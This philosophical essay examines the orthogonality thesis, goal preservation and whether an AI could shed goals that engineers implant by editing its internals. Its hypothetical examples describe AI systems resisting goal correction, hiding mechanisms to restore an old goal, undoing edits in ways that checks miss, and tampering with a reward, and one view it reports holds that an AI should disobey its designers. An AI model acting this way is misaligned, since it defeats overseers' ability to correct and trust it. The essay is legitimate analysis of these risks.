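They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

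If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, we would expect a greatly superior intellect to be able to revise its goals. People reflect on their goals, sometimes change them, and act on the new ones. The argument also runs into trouble if the word means instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs already play Go better than anyone alive, but they threaten nobody because they can't consider anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between the two thoughts is arbitrary.

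Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument (Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals. But if a paperclip agent asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs some standard of what makes one goal better than another. Its standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard changing the goal is nearly always a mistake. (This is the basis of the argument for goal preservation.)

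Häggström also denies that the line between the two thoughts is arbitrary. Calling a thought accessible to an agent can mean that the agent can consider it or that the agent can conclude it's true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing that it is. He says the same about one of Müller and Cannon's examples, the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, this thought is false, and a superintelligent Go player would reject it.

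But Müller and Cannon presumably meant that killing everyone would be *bad*, not that it would make the machine lose games. Häggström sees this difficulty and tries other readings. One is that killing all humans would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, but the machine could know this and still not care.

He is more convincing on the charge of equivocation. An agent can be intelligent enough to reflect on anything and still have no motive to change its goal. Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, but people usually do so because of other things they care about, and the clerk cared only about stations.

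But Häggström's reply depends on the agent judging everything by one fixed standard, and the critics doubt, among other things, that a very intelligent agent could keep doing that. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligence couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that in that case paperclips had never been its final goal. Fehige argued similarly about the politician who came to care about homeless people. Häggström later admitted that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

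### What if there are moral facts?

Häggström thinks his argument would fail if three claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three are necessary, because if only the first two were true, a machine might know that killing is wrong without acting on that knowledge.

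The third claim is a form of moral internalism, the view that judging that one ought to do something is necessarily connected to being motivated to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. He thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so fewer specialists probably hold both views than these numbers might suggest. Many internalists also claim only that people who are psychologically normal or practically rational will have the motive, and a machine might be neither.

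Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't protect us. Strong internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and have no inclination to follow any of it, but they deny that she would be sincerely making a moral judgement when she said "I ought to keep my promise". They would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips. Denying that the machine had made a genuine moral judgement wouldn't prevent the killing.

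An internalist might answer that the machine has failed to understand something, and so isn't really superintelligent. Yudkowsky's paperclip agent could predict with extreme accuracy what people would say and think about right and wrong. If it plans just as well without the missing understanding, the objection doesn't undermine Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because he allows that an agent could be excellent at means-ends reasoning while lacking a faculty it would need to grasp moral facts fully. The objection would undermine the thesis only if nothing could plan that well without being moved by moral facts.

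If that were so, nobody could build a superintelligence with an immoral goal, but a superintelligence might still be bad for us. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. As a compromise, he suggests that we might keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the rest of the accessible universe be used to produce pleasure.

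Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes an AI's changing goal as a path through a space of possible goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always ends at the same place. Between these two possibilities, there might be a limited number of places where it can end, and designers would then have to start the AI near a good one. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk from AI but doesn't reduce it to zero.

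### What does training tend to produce?

Dung thinks that to undermine the thesis, critics must show that a system can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. He finds some evidence against such a link in reinforcement learning, which can make systems very good at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones like the points in the boat-racing game.

This evidence comes mostly from narrow tasks. Dung leaves it open whether a system could learn to handle the full range of real-world problems from just any reward. He also assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal, which is doubtful because a system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises some arguments for AI risk, accepts that goals may generalise wrongly to some degree when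 systems meet new situations.

The philosopher Peter Railton draws on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that learning to notice what is morally relevant and learning to notice what is relevant to the truth may depend on each other. If he's right, highly capable systems would tend to acquire moral abilities by default. Dung answers that an ability to reason about morality isn't a motive to behave morally. That is true, but it's a better answer to the claim that bad goals are impossible than to the claim that training makes them unlikely.

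Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the most detailed recent argument of this second kind. He begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of telling what is relevant when there are too many possibilities to check. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible 500-word answers, and no computer could score them all against a goal. Language models avoid this problem because they have learned from human writing which next words are plausible. People choose what to write partly by their values, so the models learn those values along with the facts. Heylighen says that such a model, if asked for a way to make more paperclips, will never propose using human flesh. Removing the values and leaving only a paperclip score would bring the frame problem back.

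This is a serious objection to the strong form, since it implies that a single-minded paperclip agent would be worse at thinking. But it shows only that a planner needs *some* sense of what is relevant. A poisoner and the detective trying to catch him need to notice many of the same things. Human writing also contains many villains, and a model that can continue a crime novel has learned how they plan. Dung also points out that developers usually follow training on text with reinforcement learning, which can reward something other than what a typical author would write.

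There is some evidence that current language models behave better than the paperclip story suggests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that the models' moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit badly worded instructions. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to study robot behaviour, goes further and treats its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It concludes that common sense comes naturally as systems approach general intelligence, and that the paperclip scenario is therefore unlikely. Such results bear on the tendency claim, but they can't show that a different system with a different goal is impossible. The systems tested had also learned from human writing, so we can't tell from these results whether intelligence or that writing made them behave well.

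Other critics accept that a machine could start with a strange goal but doubt that it would keep it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objects that the paperclip story assumes, without argument, that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection. The post draws on Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", which says that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. Wolfhart Totschnig similarly argues in "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020) that the usual picture of a fixed final goal rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI might well modify its final goal as it came to understand the world better.

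For example, a machine that wants to preserve every species will find that biologists disagree about what a species is, and it will have to decide what it wants, much as the grandfather had to decide what being a good grandfather meant. But a goal that changes in this way needn't become kinder. The paperclip agent might only form a more exact idea of a paperclip. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can stay stable when a powerful system reflects on itself, and that friendly goals may not be among them.

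## Does a rational agent have to keep the goals it has?

Häggström expected a machine that wants only paperclips to turn down nearly every offer of a new goal, because it would judge each offer by the number of paperclips it would lead to. Bostrom makes the same point about intelligent agents in general:

1. An agent is more likely to act in ways that achieve its present final goals if it still has those goals in the future.
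2. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals.

Acting on this reason is goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. He thinks preserving its goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, as would staying in existence and acquiring resources. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents will therefore pursue these things, whatever they ultimately want.

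*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the extreme case of a powerful agent that switches from wanting as many paperclips as possible to wanting as few as possible. After the switch, there will probably be fewer paperclips. The agent can predict this while it still wants paperclips, so it will try to stop anyone from tampering with its goal, even if it isn't proud of the goal and has no separate wish to stay as it is.

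The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent drops as soon as they stop being useful.

Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program can copy itself and move between machines, so it may not need any particular copy to keep running, as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

### Reasons to change a final goal

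Other considerations can outweigh this reason, and Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- Social signalling: other agents may be able to see an agent's goals and treat it accordingly. If nobody will trade with an agent that might break its word, it could adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let potential partners check that it has done so.
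- Social preferences: others may care what goals the agent has, and it could change them to please those others or to frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals: one of an agent's final goals may be to become the kind of agent that acts out of compassion.
- Storage costs: an agent's goals may include detailed provisions for situations that will almost certainly never arise. If storing these costs more than they are likely to be worth, the agent has a reason to delete them.

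In each case, the agent judges the change by the goals it already has. If a paperclip agent deletes its rules for counting paperclips on planets it will never reach, it does so to free up memory for making paperclips. The agent that wants to become compassionate would fail at one of its present goals if it stayed as it was.

Bostrom mentions two stranger possibilities in footnotes. If an agent's picture of the world changes enough, it may have to translate its goal into new terms. An agent might also adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere in the universe were doing the same. Only an agent that chooses actions partly for what they are evidence of would reason like this, and Bostrom points out that it could get the same result without changing its goals, by always acting as if it had changed them.

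People often seem happy to let their goals change. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps she already wants to be a person who cares about somebody like this, or wants the experience of being a parent, which includes this change. Kate, who wanted a career and came to love surgery, was in a similar position. Bostrom also suggests that we let our goals drift partly because we don't know exactly what they are. If so, when our goals appear to change, we are sometimes only correcting our beliefs about what we wanted, as Fehige said of the politician who came to care about homeless people.

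### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that giving up the goal is a failure to take a required means.

One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and decides to drop it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. It's hard to find a time at which she went wrong. Nobody offered her cake on Monday night, so she didn't pass up a chance to eat any, and by the time she declined some on Tuesday, she no longer had the goal.

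The argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. If Ronya had an excellent reason to go on wanting cake, she might fail in ends-rationality by dropping the goal. But Bostrom and others who predict goal preservation are concerned with means-rationality. They want their prediction to cover agents with almost any final goal, including goals nobody has good reason to adopt. An agent that did choose its ends for reasons might also find a reason to give one up.

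This makes some familiar examples less helpful than they look. People who write about AI often point out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. He surely would, but he believes that killing is wrong, and this may give him a reason, independent of means-rationality, not to become a killer. Southan and colleagues argue that a case for goal preservation in every rational agent can't assume that there are moral truths of this kind.

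A person may also have a reason to keep a goal because she would be worse off without it. If she stops wanting to see her friends, for example, she may become lonely, and we can say she made a mistake about her own good. But a superintelligent machine might have no well-being, and the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to such machines too.

### Marian and the blue wall

A common reply to the timing problem adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she does something else.

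According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational. On the first day she wants the wall to be blue and she is painting it. On the second day she isn't painting it, but she no longer wants it to be blue. Critics answer that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it. She makes the same mistake as the woman who wants to stay dry but leaves her umbrella at home.

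Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it's normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means it needs. Marian would be making a mistake if she threw her brushes into a canal on the first evening while intending to finish the wall in the morning. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Without her brushes, Marian would fail to do something she still wanted to do, but if she lost the goal, she would never fail at a goal she had at the time.

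I think the critics have the stronger argument. Means-rationality concerns whether people take the means to their ends, not whether they achieve those ends. If a neighbour unexpectedly finished the wall, Marian would get what she had wanted on the first day, but she would still have been foolish to ignore the button.

The exception would also excuse too much. Suppose a woman knows that an illness will soon make her indifferent to her children. She wants them to go to university, and she can secure the money for it by signing a form at the bank today. If she doesn't bother to sign, she has neglected a means to something she wants, even though she'll no longer want it when the fees are due. Southan and colleagues could say that this case is different because signing the form isn't itself her goal. But they made the exception because the failure comes after the goal has gone, which is also true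 here.

Marian also violates the instrumental principle on its wide-scope reading, which lets people give up an end instead of taking the means, because she goes on wanting a blue wall for the whole of the first day. If she had simply stopped wanting one as she looked at the button, she would have satisfied the principle. So Southan and colleagues are right that an agent can lose a goal without violating means-rationality. But an agent that gets rid of a goal by taking some step, such as rewriting part of its own program, decides on that step while it still has the goal. Unless the step serves something else it wants, it is acting against what it wants.

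This conclusion assumes that the agent wants the outcome whether or not it will still want it later. Many desires are conditional. Most people who look forward to cake on Tuesday, for example, want it only if they still feel like cake then. If every goal were like this, the timing argument would succeed, because an agent could drop a goal without failing to achieve anything it had cared about. But Bostrom's paperclip agent wants there to be as many paperclips as possible in the future, whether or not it still wants them then.

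Southan says in an online discussion that the paper "has a narrow target", the argument that instrumental rationality by itself leads agents to keep their goals. He finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons, for instance because people will build systems that care about the future roughly as people do.

### Which goal scores the future?

Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips makes 10 a day and will run for ten days. At the end of the first day, it can switch to the goal of making thumbtacks. It could make 20 of those a day, but it would make no more paperclips. If we give it a point for each item that its goal favours, the totals depend on which goal we use and on whether the agent foresees how the switch will affect its behaviour.

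| How the agent scores the ten days | Keep the goal | Switch | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its current goal, foreseeing the change | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 + 9 × 0 = 10 | Keeps the goal |
| By whichever goal it will have each day | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 + 9 × 20 = 190 | Switches |
| By its current goal, without foreseeing the change | 100 | 100 | Has no preference |

In the last case, the agent expects to keep making paperclips whether or not it changes its goal, so it seems to lose nothing by switching.

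The total of 190 comes from adding thumbtacks to paperclips as if they were worth the same, although neither goal includes a way to compare them. An agent that scored the future this way would get an even higher total by choosing an easier goal. For example, it could want the sky to contain stars and give itself a point for each one.

Southan and colleagues ask whether an agent ever neglects a goal that it has at the time. They don't claim that the agent would gain by switching, so their argument doesn't depend on the 190. If the agent switches, the nine days without paperclips come after it has stopped wanting any, so on their view there is nothing to criticise. But if we judge the switch by what the agent wanted when it made the choice, those nine days are a loss of 90 paperclips.

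### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves general results that match the three rows of the table. At each step in the paper's model, the agent acts in the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step gives it a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, the most total utility it can get is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

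A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives the maximum utility, 1, to everything that could happen, since this guarantees the highest possible total.

An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but ignores how changing itself would affect its later actions. It therefore rates two plans equally if they differ only in such a change. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could damage itself by accident.

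A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that its later self will act on whatever utility function it is given. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts by choosing optimally, its later versions will keep choosing the best actions by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster.

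Their example is an intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would type the command, and would then only need to make sure that nobody changed the function back. A realistic agent would not type the command, because it would see that its later self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

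These results make the dispute about goal preservation more precise, but they don't show that intelligent agents will preserve their goals. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, because they are defined as aiming at that. Whether a real system resembles the realistic agent depends on how people built it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that building an agent to maximise its utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning, gives it an incentive to modify itself.

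Greater intelligence would not settle the matter either. It might make an ignorant agent realise that changing its goal would change its behaviour, and the agent would then start to protect the goal. But a hedonistic agent could become much more intelligent without starting to evaluate the future by its present goal, and the added intelligence might only help it find the command sooner.

The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and that no one else can change the agent's goal. It doesn't rule out another way of cheating at chess, in which a realistic agent whose goal is to receive a high reward could tamper with the chess program so that it sent the reward without a win.

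Realistic agents are safe only if they start with the right goal. If designers discover that they specified the goal badly, the agent will resist correction. A similar problem can arise with an agent designed to change its utility function as it learns what people value. The agent may do better by its present utility function if it modifies itself to stop learning.

### Goals chosen at random

An agent that judges the future by its present goals might still have reason, by those goals, to change them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine which choices instrumental rationality favours if an agent's desires are selected at random. He finds that it is biased towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance.

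A simple case shows where a bias of this kind could come from. Suppose an agent will later choose between two outcomes, and we draw the value it now places on each at random from between 0 and 1. If it keeps its desires, it will pick the outcome it values more, which is worth 2/3 on average. If unrelated desires replace its own, it is equally likely to pick either outcome, so its choice is worth 1/2 on average by its present desires. If its desires are reversed, as when the paperclip agent comes to want as few paperclips as possible, it will pick the outcome it now values less, which is worth 1/3 on average.

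A bias towards keeping its current desires doesn't guarantee that a rational agent will keep them, and the calculation assumes that the agent has nothing to gain from the change itself. It also scores outcomes by the agent's current desires, so it can't be used to persuade someone who doubts that an agent should score them that way.

Still, goal preservation holds up better under this kind of examination than some other tendencies people expect in AI. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals but doesn't think power is one of them. The paper also explains that choosing final goals at random is meant to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants. The agents people actually build won't have random goals, and a bias across all possible goals may tell us little about a particular one.

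### Promises that require a new goal

Of Bostrom's cases, social signalling could lead to the biggest changes. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop it in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, with a game between an AI and a woman called Alice. The AI wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. But once she has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean.

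Suppose the AI can make 50 paperclips if Alice is mean and 100 if she is nice, and that the reward would cost it 20 of the 100. The game then goes as follows:

1. If Alice is nice, the AI can pay her and have 80 paperclips, or break its promise and have 100. Since it cares only about paperclips, it will break its promise.
2. Alice knows this, so she is mean, and the AI makes 50.
3. Now suppose the AI first changes its goal, in a way that Alice can see, so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 30 paperclips.
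4. If Alice is nice, paying her is worth 80 to the AI and breaking the promise is worth 100 − 30 = 70. It will pay.
5. Alice knows this too, so she is nice, and the AI ends up with 80 paperclips.

The AI gets 30 more paperclips by ceasing to care only about paperclips. It could also make its threats credible by giving itself the goal of carrying them out.

A reputation for honesty could sometimes serve the same purpose, since an AI that expects to deal with many people has a reason not to cheat the first one. But the profit from cheating once may outweigh the damage to its reputation. An AI that can rewrite its goals might also cheat Alice and then rewrite them to win back everyone's trust, so she has less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation.

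Miller and his co-authors think three conditions will account for most cases of this kind: the AI expects that changing its goal will serve the old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its goal. An AI far more powerful than everyone else therefore has little reason to change its goal. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes. If many AIs of similar power are competing and those that fall slightly behind don't survive, each may give up nearly all of its original goal.

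The paper presents this as a problem for the orthogonality thesis, because an AI's level of intelligence would affect which goals it ended up with, though it says such cases can also count against goal preservation. Such cases do count against the claim that a rational agent always keeps its goals. But the paper also holds that a rational AI should change its goal if and only if it expects to do better by its *current* goal. Bostrom uses the same standard, so the case of Alice gives no support to the timing argument.

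It does show that the standard allows an agent's goals to change greatly over time. The paper opens with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Then it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that would restore the old goal, and planted false memories to conceal it. It uses a lot of computing power to look for this mechanism, because it wants to protect its new goal.

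## Could an AI reason its way out of a goal implanted by editing?

The AI in that story chose its new goal. Engineers might instead choose a goal for an AI and put it in by editing the AI's internals. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, describes how they could do this to a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical settings that training adjusts. He imagines that researchers have excellent interpretability tools, meaning tools for working out what is going on inside a network. They would then:

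1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the process by which the network searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for plans that achieve what the concept stands for.

Wentworth thinks that in practice engineers would probably have to write their target in the network's internal language, because they wouldn't find a ready-made concept that matched it. They might also have to repeat the procedure during training, so that the system didn't become dangerous before they edited its goal.

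Editing an AI's goal directly is attractive because training shapes the goal only indirectly, so the AI may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. Engineers who set the goal themselves would avoid that problem, though they would still have to pick the right one. Wentworth wouldn't want to try this on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

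### Is there a search to retarget?

The proposal assumes that the network has concepts close enough to ours and plans with a general search process that would work for almost any target. Wentworth thinks people have such a process. For example, a colleague of his has had to find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours who complained about a party, and ship books abroad in time for Christmas, and could switch between these jobs without any redesign of the colleague's mind. Wentworth expects that a person whose search was hardwired to one target would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human being.

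Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted the systems we care about would work this way. A system that can do 10<sup>15</sup> calculations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the work goes into coming up with those plans. Changing how the system chooses between them may not help much if they all still suit its old goal.

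Wentworth answered that there are general methods for making good plans. For example, to find a route through a maze, we can first ignore the walls and measure how far each point is from the exit in a straight line. This gives a rough guide to which way to go that works for any start and exit.

Shah also asked what would choose the problems for the search to work on. If a network uses its search as a tool, some other part of the network must control when the search runs and on which problems, and retargeting the search would leave that part unchanged. Wentworth said that engineers should retarget only the outermost search, which sets the problems for all the others. Shah agreed that a network could have this structure but expected real ones to rely more on habits suited to their training. Neither had measurements to settle the matter.

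### Why the new goal might stay

Suppose that the edit works. The prediction in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a generally intelligent AI won't conclude that its goals are pointless concerns goals in general, but Wentworth's remark about the hardwired person suggests that he would expect the same of an implanted one. Neither source sets out the argument in full. The following steps are a reconstruction, in which a "clean" edit is one that removes every trace of the old goal:

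1. The edit replaces the AI's final goal and leaves its reasoning intact.
2. Reasoning can find fault with a final goal only by exposing a false belief behind it or a conflict with another motive.
3. After a clean edit, the AI has no other motive that opposes the new goal.
4. So no sound deliberative route leads from the AI's motives to rejecting the new goal.
5. By the standard of the new goal, the AI nearly always does better to keep that goal than to lose it.

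The conclusion is that the AI will keep the new goal.

For example, suppose a museum has an AI whose only final goal is to catalogue beetles, and engineers edit it to want to catalogue moths instead. It remembers having wanted to catalogue beetles, knows who changed it and why, and can work out how to change itself back. According to the argument, it won't change itself back, because then fewer moths would be catalogued.

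### Reasoning built for another goal

The argument assumes that an AI's reasoning would work as well for a goal about moths as it did for one about beetles. Mark Xu, who also replied to Wentworth, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. It combines a search through possible moves with specialised methods for judging which positions are likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, the search would still run, but its methods for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The program would have to relearn much of its skill.

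The museum's AI might be in the same position. It has spent years learning which drawers are likely to hold rare beetles, and now it keeps opening those drawers. This habit doesn't give it a reason to reject its new goal of finding moths, and it will try to break the habit if it notices it is finding few. But it may behave for a long time as though it still cared about beetles. If engineers then train it to find moths better, the training could change its goal again.

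If the network uses the same internal concept of a moth both to represent its goal and to store what it knows about moths, an edit that changed the concept to make it a better target might also change the AI's beliefs. So we can't assume that any particular edit would replace the goal and leave the reasoning intact.

### What could reasoning find wrong?

The argument is incomplete because it allows that reasoning can expose a false belief behind a goal (step two) but doesn't rule out that the implanted goal rests on such a belief (step three). Suppose engineers implant the goal of keeping a certain lake as nature made it, using a concept of the lake that the network learned from tourist brochures. Later the AI reads the council's records and discovers that the lake is a flooded quarry. It is then in the same position as the man whose great-aunt invented his heroic ancestor. The argument therefore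 needs to add that the implanted goal doesn't rest on a mistake, which is more plausible for counting moths than for a goal as complicated as promoting human values.

On the instrumentalist view, the AI wouldn't find a mistake in its goal just by learning where the goal came from. If you discovered that you believed in a coming flood only because a hypnotist had told you to, you would have good grounds to doubt it, because he would have made you believe it whether or not a flood was coming. A final goal isn't true or false, so this reason for doubt doesn't apply to it. The retired clerk's doctor couldn't talk him out of visiting stations by reminding him why he had started, and plenty of people love their home town while knowing that they do so only because they happened to grow up there.

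A philosopher who thinks reason can assess final goals will deny the second step. Michael Smith might say that an AI that wants only to catalogue moths hasn't finished reasoning until it has the desires that every rational creature would share. Korsgaard could add that any principles of reason that condemned the goal would apply even to motives that engineers had recently installed.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, a machine and an extraterrestrial can all see that a mathematical proof is correct, so it doesn't matter which of them proves the theorem. If moral truths are similar, an AI might discover them in the same way and find that the values its designers gave it were wrong. She argues that a genuine moral agent that discovered this would have an obligation to disobey its designers. This would defeat the second step if she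 is right about moral truth, but philosophers already disagree about that, so the argument about implanted goals can't be more secure than the instrumentalism it relies on.

### If some of the old goal survives

An instrumentalist can also reject the conclusion, because an edit may not remove every motive that opposes the new goal. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps start enjoying killing them. She thinks anyone with a moral sense would refuse it, even for a reward. If somebody slipped the pill into a man's coffee, he would no longer have the compassion to make him look for an antidote. But he might hate having been drugged, or want to stay married, and either motive could send him to a doctor.

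The museum's AI is like this man if the edit leaves it with some interest in beetles. Suppose that restoring the old goal would cost 40 units as judged by the moth goal and gain 60 units as judged by the beetle goal. Let *w* be the share of the AI's concern that still goes to beetles, so that 1 − *w* goes to moths. (This assumes that the AI has some way of comparing the two.) It will undo the edit if

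60*w* > 40(1 − *w*),

which means that 100*w* > 40, or *w* > 0.4.

| Share that survives, *w* | Weighted gain, 60*w* | Weighted cost, 40(1 − *w*) | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | Keeps the new goal |
| 0.3 | 18 | 28 | Keeps the new goal |
| 0.4 | 24 | 24 | Has no preference |
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | Undoes the edit |

At 0.5, the AI makes no mistake by instrumentalist standards when it gets rid of the implanted goal, because doing so best serves its current mixture of goals.

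The threshold depends on the sizes of the possible gain and loss. If undoing the edit lost only 10 units by the moth goal and gained 90 by the beetle goal, a share above 0.1 would be enough. The risk of getting caught raises the threshold. With the original numbers, suppose an attempt works only half the time, and after a failure the museum switches the AI off for a while, which loses 10 units by either goal. The expected gain is then half of (100*w* − 40) minus half of 10, or 50*w* − 25, so the AI will try only if *w* is above 0.5.

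A smaller share can still affect what the AI does. At 0.3, the AI won't restore its old goal, but it might spend the last few minutes of the day on a drawer of beetles. If doing so gains 10 units by the beetle goal and loses 2 by the moth goal, the weighted gain of 3 exceeds the weighted loss of 1.4. Engineers who checked only whether the AI tried to undo the edit would conclude that the edit had fully replaced the old goal.

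The opposing motive could come from the AI's broader personality rather than a remnant of the old goal. Sekatskaya thinks that advanced AIs may develop a "stable personality frame", which includes an agent's basic reasoning abilities, lasting preferences and higher-order goals. On her view, an agent can change freely if the changes fit this frame, but an edit from outside is more like hypnosis. She expects an AI with such a frame to treat values that people force on it as constraints and to look for ways to remove them.

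That may be right about an edit that leaves most of the frame in place. But it requires the AI to keep some preference that the new values frustrate. If the edit also removed its preference for running its own life, it would have no objection to the values its engineers chose. Other leftover motives could even help the new goal last. An AI that wanted to do what the museum asked would have an extra reason to keep cataloguing moths for as long as the museum wanted it to.

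An AI that expected the edit could also have hidden a mechanism for restoring its old goal, and the edit could miss it. The AI in the paperclip story feared this.

### Giving up a goal that has nothing wrong with it

Even if the edit is clean, the fourth step doesn't show that the AI will keep its goal. An agent can have a good reason to give up a goal it finds no fault with, as the AI that promised Alice a reward did.

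Even setting aside the timing problem, the step about preserving the goal applies only to an agent that judges the future by its present goal and foresees what would happen if that goal changed. A search process that engineers have directed at a target may do neither. It could look for plans that produce moth records without considering plans that would keep its target from being changed.

An AI that wants to protect its goal may fail. The museum could accidentally overwrite the goal by training the AI on new data, or a hardware fault could erase it. Instrumentalists can accept this, and even expect the implanted goal to disappear soon, just as they can accept that a head injury may end a man's love of chess.

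### Reasons that the AI might not heed

Suppose the AI decides to catch its own moths with enormous light traps, and it can get enough electricity only by cutting off a hospital. If there are external reasons, the patients' lives may give it a reason to abandon its goal, regardless of what it wants. But what it does will depend on whether it responds to considerations that its motives don't already make important to it.

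| | The AI responds only to what its motives make important | The AI also responds to other considerations |
|---|---|---|
| **External reasons exist** | It has a reason to give up the goal, but its reasoning won't lead it to do so | It may recognise the reason and give up the goal |
| **External reasons don't exist** | It has no reason to give up the goal, and its reasoning won't lead it to do so | Thinking about the patients may still make it give up the goal, but it hasn't corrected a mistake |

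("Motives" here means the things that the AI wants. Williams's motivational set is broader, and he could say that an AI in the right-hand column has a disposition to respond to the patients, so that their lives give it an internal reason after all.)

In both cases on the left, the hospital's lights go out. A philosopher who believes in external reasons will say that the AI is ignoring an overwhelming reason, and one who doesn't will say that it has no such reason, but their disagreement doesn't change the outcome. Sekatskaya, who takes moral realism seriously, points out that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to act on it, since people often break moral laws, unlike physical ones. She claims only that objective moral truths would give humans and AIs a decent chance of agreeing about values.

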